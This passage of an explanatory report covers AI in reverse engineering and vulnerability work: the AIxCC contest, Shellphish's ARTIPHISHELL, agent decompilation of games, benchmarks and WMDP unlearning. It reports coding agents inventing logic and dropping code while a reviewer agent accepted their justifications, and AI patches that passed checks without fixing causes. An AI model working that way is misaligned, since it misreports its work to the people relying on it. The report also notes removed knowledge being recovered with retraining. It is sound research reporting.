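People who used the vulnerability feature more also understood less overall, though some may have turned to it because they were already stuck. The three false overflows are the study's best evidence of harm, because the researchers could trace the error from the LLM's answer to the write-up. The ban on running the program probably made the harm worse, since an analyst with a debugger could have tested the claim.

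### Does it matter when people ask?

The researchers also compared the ten participants who had the highest understanding rates when using the LLM with the ten who had the lowest. The two groups made a similar number of requests (29 and 37 on average), but the top ten asked about the same function fewer times (1.71 against 3.43). They also used the LLM less on long functions. Nine of the top ten usually made all their requests about a function on their first visit to it. Participants who worked this way averaged 0.13 points a minute, compared with 0.08 for all LLM users. There were 11 such participants according to the paper's text, but 14 according to its chart.

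Basque and colleagues conclude that LLMs help most when an analyst first looks at a function. They may be right, but their evidence is weak. They picked the two groups by their results and then looked for differences. Nine of the bottom ten were novices, so the difference in strategy may just reflect a difference in skill. Cause and effect could also be reversed, because someone who doesn't understand a function will return to it and ask again. To test whether timing matters, researchers would have to tell randomly chosen participants when to use the LLM.

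Previous experience with LLMs made no measurable difference to understanding. Experienced users were more sparing, with 20 requests per program against 35.

### Agents that work without an analyst

The paper concludes that LLMs "augment analysts rather than replace them". That fairly describes a 2024 model answering questions about one function at a time. By autumn 2026, people were giving whole programs to AI agents, which can run tools and work for hours without supervision.

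Video games provided the most visible examples. On 15 October 2026 decomp.dev, a site where hobbyists tracked their progress in rebuilding games' source code, announced that it was closing. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that the site's administrator said AI had broken the community side of the work. Rebuilding a moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years. The administrator said that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had sped this up significantly, given "the right guidance, human input, and code reviews".

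Many of these projects aim for source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original game, so an agent can check its own work thousands of times without human help. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) gives this check as the main reason the work suits AI. It also notes that volunteers had spent five or six years on many of the headline projects before AI completed the remaining work.

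Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes what happened without such a check. Over three months, Maurice Heumann and a few collaborators had agents decompile a first-person shooter, which Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies as the 2009 game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2. After a month the agents had covered about 80% of the game, and it started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong because the agents had invented some logic and removed other parts they judged unnecessary. A separate agent reviewed the code but tended to accept whatever justification the first agent had written in the comments.

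Heumann responded with an automatic test of whether each function matched the original. By October, 83% of the functions matched byte for byte, according to Tom's Hardware. People still set the goal, wrote the agents' rules and noticed that the early code was wrong, but they no longer had to read the game function by function.

A malware analyst, though, wants to know what a program does rather than match its bytes, and there is usually no reference answer to check against. Tests of this broader ability have changed quickly. *CREBench* (April 2026), which used 432 challenges based on encryption programs, found that humans still had an advantage over LLMs. Results on older CTF challenges are hard to interpret because a model may remember a published solution, as Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reveree*.

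In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by writing 19 new programs and keeping them private. The programs average about 16,900 lines, nearly 40 times the size of those in Basque's experiment. The tasks include working out an unknown network protocol and undoing the damage done by simulated malware. Under standard conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the test cases and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. GPT-6 Astra, with no spending limit and its cyber safeguards switched off, reached 99.2%.

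That last figure counts a success if any of four attempts is right. An agent that succeeded 70% of the time, independently on each attempt, would get the same score, since 1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.992. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on a single attempt may well be higher. Spence and colleagues say that reliably picking out the correct attempt is still a significant challenge. Their benchmark uses a grading program to do this, which an analyst with real malware wouldn't have.

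So "augment rather than replace" is out of date as a general claim about reverse engineering. Agents can now do much of the reading, and the strongest reason to keep an analyst involved is to check answers that no program can grade. Basque's experiment doesn't show how well people check such answers with today's models. Other researchers could repeat it, since its platform and both test programs are public, but the programs may be in newer models' training data.

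## Attack and defence: AIxCC, the WMDP benchmark and Wang's stated views

A claim to have found a flaw is easier to check than a description of what a program does, because an input that crashes the program shows that something is wrong with it. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, relied on this. It was the successor to the contest in which Mechanical Phish came third, and the systems again had to work without human help, but this time the targets were real open-source projects in C and Java, and the systems had the source code. In the final, each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 in LLM credits.

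Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of AIxCC in *SoK*, for which they studied the finalists' code and the organisers' records. Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, home of the winning team, but all the finalist teams could review the passages about their own work before submission.

### The task

Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal, and seven reached the final, which was held in August 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. The organisers planted 63 flaws in projects such as curl and Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, using old bugs as inspiration, so that an LLM couldn't rely on a memorised answer. Systems had 12 hours to search a whole codebase and six hours to search a recent change to one.

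An input that triggered a flaw earned up to 2 points and a working patch up to 6. Judging whether another tool's warning was real earned up to 1 point, and correctly linking all the findings about one flaw earned up to 7. For everything except the linking, the value fell steadily to half by the deadline:

points = full value × (0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time))

A patch submitted three hours into a 12-hour task was therefore worth 6 × (0.5 + 9/24) = 5.25 points. The organisers then multiplied each task's score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of accurate submissions. The penalty was negligible at 90% accuracy and only about 6% at 50%. They tested patches against every team's triggering inputs, so a patch that blocked only its author's input could still fail.

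### How ARTIPHISHELL worked

Zhang and colleagues counted 53 components in Shellphish's system, ARTIPHISHELL. UC Santa Barbara's *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round* (2025) mentions more than sixty AI agents. A custom platform started the components as needed and passed results between them.

Fuzzing was still central, and LLMs helped the fuzzers produce better inputs. If a program reads URLs, for example, most random changes to a URL produce something the program rejects at once, so the fuzzer rarely tests the code behind the first checks. A grammar specifies that a URL has a scheme, a host and a path, so the fuzzer can vary each part and keep the whole valid. In a component called Grammar Guy, an LLM wrote such grammars and revised them based on which code the inputs had failed to reach. The rival company Trail of Bits singled out Grammar Guy for praise in *AIxCC finals*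 (2025).

Shellphish was also the only team whose LLM annotated programs to mark which internal values the fuzzer should count as progress. These annotations let the fuzzer build on near misses, which AFL discarded.

ARTIPHISHELL also searched for flaws by reading the code. Conventional analysers and LLMs flagged suspicious places, which the system ranked by weighted vote. An LLM agent then tried to write an input that triggered each one. The fuzzer used the agent's attempts as starting points and sent its own results back to the agent.

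To write patches, ARTIPHISHELL used an LLM agent that explored the code freely and a simpler component that gave an LLM the results of conventional analysis and asked for a minimal fix in one attempt. It rebuilt the program with each patch, reran the triggering inputs and the project's own tests, asked an LLM to judge the fix, and fuzzed the patched program for five minutes. It then waited at least an hour to choose a small set of patches that covered all the crashes. The wait lowered each patch's score by a quarter of a point on a 12-hour task and half a point on a six-hour one.

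Wang was one of four faculty advisers from Arizona State. According to ASU News' *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition* (2024), he collaborated on ARTIPHISHELL with Adam Doupé, Yan Shoshitaishvili, Tiffany Bao and their students. He also helped organise the Shellphish Support Syndicate, the small business behind the university's part of the team. Wil Gibbs, a doctoral student, co-led the team. The published accounts don't identify which parts of the system Wang designed or built.

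### What the final showed

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) originally gave the number of planted flaws as 70, and some accounts may still use that figure. The corrected version gives the patch rate as 68% of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of the flaws planted and 80% of those found. The systems also found unplanted flaws, of which DARPA counted 18, with 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched.

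The best-known figure from the final is a cost of about $152 per task. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, each task counted as a success is any one triggering input, patch, judged warning or set of linked findings. The ACTION Institute, which Giovanni Vigna directs, mistakenly describes the figure as the average cost of identifying and patching a vulnerability. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 each implies about 2,360 successes. If all seven teams had triggered, patched and linked all 63 planted flaws and judged all 13 warnings, there would have been only 7 × (3 × 63 + 13) = 1,414 successes, so the count probably includes many duplicates. One system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 triggering inputs for a single flaw. Dividing total spending by the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched gives about $8,300 each, before the cost of building the systems.

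The LLMs seem to have helped. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same projects, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The teams found 22 that it missed, 14 of them in Java. But in 15 of those 22 cases, the systems knew which code had recently changed, which greatly narrows the search.

| Team | Triggering inputs | Patches | All Java points | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
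| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 122.1 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 63.8 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 106.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 53.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 38.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 29.7 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 9.6 |

Shellphish came fifth with 135.9 points. Zhang and colleagues judge that ARTIPHISHELL had the broadest range of techniques but was "over-engineered at the expense of reliability". It missed flaws that basic methods could handle, partly because of a configuration problem. They estimate that a reliable system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

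Reliability may not fully explain Shellphish's fifth place. Nearly all the Java flaws came early in the final, when most systems were still running, so the Java scores are a better measure of ability than the totals. Shellphish was fifth in Java too. It also used LLMs sparingly, spending $2,900 on queries during the final, against $29,400 for the winner, according to Trail of Bits (2025). The low spending could reflect the system's design or components that weren't running.

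All the patches that ARTIPHISHELL did submit were correct, and Shellphish had the smallest accuracy penalty of any team. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the system's strict filtering and partly to the particular flaws it happened to patch.

Their own experiment shows why filtering matters, since a patch can stop a crash without being correct. They gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running a model from early 2025, a working trigger for each planted flaw. Human reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches that had passed every automatic check. For example, an agent might respond to an infinite loop by capping the number of iterations without fixing the cause.

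### Taking the source code away

AIxCC's systems could read the source code, whereas Wang's decompilation research deals with programs whose source is unavailable. Zion Basque connected the two in a talk after the final, *Your AI Is Only as Smart as Your Decompiler*. He writes in the abstract that LLMs' "program comprehension collapses" without source code, and that small decompilation errors derail otherwise capable models.

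A 2025 progress report from Arizona State, published on the research site SoS-VO, gives some early support for this. The researchers asked LLMs to patch bugs in decompiled code from nginx, a web server. The LLMs tended to reason better when the code had a lower graph edit distance from the source, especially a distance of zero. The SAILR paper left open whether structurally closer code is more useful to a reader. This result is relevant to that question, but it is preliminary, comes without figures and concerns LLMs, not people. The report doesn't list Wang among the project's staff.

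The word "collapses" now looks too strong. In Hex-Rays' *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration*, a Shellphish member describes the 2026 qualifying round for DEF CON's contest. None of the players had a decompiler open, because they were all supervising Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which operated the decompiler itself. In the team's early experiments, one agent could fully reverse engineer most of the binaries on an ordinary system. People suggested approaches, discarded exploits that didn't work and stepped in on the harder tasks, where the agents got stuck.

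### WMDP and unlearning

An agent that can do this is also useful to attackers. One proposed safeguard is unlearning, changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) offered a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it. The March 2024 paper's author list includes Shoshitaishvili but not Wang, and dblp's list of Wang's publications up to June 2024 (*Ruoyu Wang 0001*) doesn't include the paper either. The paper is therefore better evidence of a close colleague's work than of Wang's position.

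WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Specialists wrote the nearly 2,000 cybersecurity questions around the stages of an attack: reconnaissance, preparing a weapon, exploitation, and what an intruder does once inside. Publishing the most dangerous information in a test would spread it, so Li and colleagues filtered out sensitive material and asked about knowledge that leads up to it, forms part of it or is closely related to it. They expect a model that knows the dangerous material to know these things too, so they use the questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

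Their unlearning method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), works on a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads. It trains the model on two kinds of text. For hazardous text, the training pushes the activations at one layer towards a fixed random direction. For harmless text, it keeps them close to what they were before. If h is the original activation, h′ the new one, u the random direction and c a scaling number, then training minimises

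average of ‖h′ − c·u‖² on hazardous text + α × average of ‖h′ − h‖² on harmless text

The number α sets the weight given to preserving the model's other abilities. Later layers receive something close to noise when the model processes text about exploits, and roughly the usual signal when it processes an encyclopaedia article.

On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU cut accuracy on the cyber questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model lost about five-sixths of its advantage over chance. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The drop was larger in related subjects such as computer security, which is a problem for anyone who wants the model's help with defence.

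Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. An analyst has to recognise an exploit technique to explain malware that uses it. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could give vetted users a version of the model from which this knowledge hasn't been removed. AI companies now restrict access in a similar way, through programs such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, but they use safeguards around the model rather than unlearning.

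Another objection is that choosing the right answer from four options is very different from breaking into a system. A model that doesn't know the basics will probably struggle to attack anything, but a high score doesn't show that it can carry out an attack. A low score is less reassuring after unlearning, because later researchers recovered much of the supposedly removed knowledge, sometimes with very little further training.

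Researchers still use WMDP to compare unlearning methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that lowers the cyber score further than RMU while preserving slightly more general knowledge. But the tests used two small models from 2023, Zephyr-7B and Phi-1.5B, so they don't show whether unlearning would work on models that can find serious flaws.

In 2026, the more informative tests for those models require them to carry out security tasks. CyberGym, for example, asks a model to produce an input that triggers a real vulnerability. LLMs' success rate on it rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Spence and colleagues' private tasks require models to reverse-engineer binaries.

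### What Wang has said about AI

Wang's public comments are mostly about tools, and no general statement by him on the risks of AI has come to light. In a 2022 interview with ASU News about his decompilation research, he said he wanted to turn malware into "accurate, concise and human-readable source code". He said the work would also help people protect old software whose source they couldn't obtain. His group would use advances in natural language processing to generate decompilation rules, and he promised to release all the results as open source. These remarks predate ChatGPT. They make a case for better defensive tools but don't address what happens when attackers have them too.

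The closest thing to a published assessment of LLMs by Wang from that period is *Exploring the Limits of ChatGPT in Software Security Applications* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which he co-authored. Wang and his colleagues tested ChatGPT on tasks including finding and repairing flaws and decompiling code. They were impressed overall, and surprised that it could decompile short programs from assembly. But its accuracy at detecting vulnerabilities fell from 98% on synthetic programs to 66% on real ones. They concluded that such limitations made it less useful for real software development, and called for research on integrating it into security work. The paper's description of LLMs is now out of date, but its warning about synthetic tests still applies, including to AIxCC's planted flaws.

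Wang's colleagues have said more. Shoshitaishvili argues that attackers "won't hesitate" to use AI agents, so academics who don't study them will fall behind. He and his team organised SynSec, a conference on security research done by AI, for 22–23 October 2026. Under the plan described in ASU Engineering's *When hackers are no longer human*, main-track papers had to list an AI as first author and document the human contributions. AI reviewers would assess the submissions, while a "shadow" committee of human experts read the same papers for comparison. Doupé wants researchers to work out how AI can give defenders the advantage.

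Gibbs is more wary of the models themselves. In ASU Engineering's *From hackademic to funded founder*, he warns that their answers can look correct "up until the point that you have a problem". His start-up, also called Artiphishell, tries to reproduce the vulnerabilities that other tools warn about. In one test, about 50 of 1,000 warnings were real vulnerabilities.

Vigna is the most optimistic about defence. He told the ACTION Institute that autonomous agents offer a way to secure the world's software supply chain "at a fraction of current costs".

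### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Whether defenders gain depends on how fast they can fix the flaws AI finds. The largest public record comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. Selected companies and open-source groups use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of the results.

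In November the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in the ledger, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes.

The 217 flaws marked as fixed are about 0.6% of the 37,966 findings, but this understates the repair rate because most findings had never reached anyone who could fix them. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, so the share of reported flaws marked as fixed is closer to 4%. Much of the delay comes before flaws reach maintainers. In October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of Anthropic's more than 29,000 candidate flaws.

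The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. In May Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had more than five times the usual number of patches. The backlog is therefore strong evidence of a bottleneck in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, but much weaker evidence of one at large companies.

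Smaller efforts have done better. According to OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's open-source security group, the Fuzzing Brain team has used its AIxCC system to find 62 flaws in 26 projects since the contest, and maintainers have patched 36 of them. That averages two or three reports per project, which a maintainer can handle more easily than hundreds.

LLMs can write patches as well, but someone still has to check them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complex vulnerabilities. Few of the patches closed every known route to the flaw without changing how the software behaved. The researchers chose hard cases, and stronger models have come out since. But the failures resemble those in AIxCC, where patches passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem.

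For devices such as routers, a correct patch may never arrive. ASU Engineering's list of stories featuring Wang includes one on research that found more than a million vulnerable routers and cameras still online. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting a device, somebody else has to repair the binary. Wang co-authored a 2022 preprint on making such repairs by decompiling part of a program, fixing it and recompiling it. Agents that can read binaries could make this much easier, but they also make it easier to attack devices that nobody repairs.
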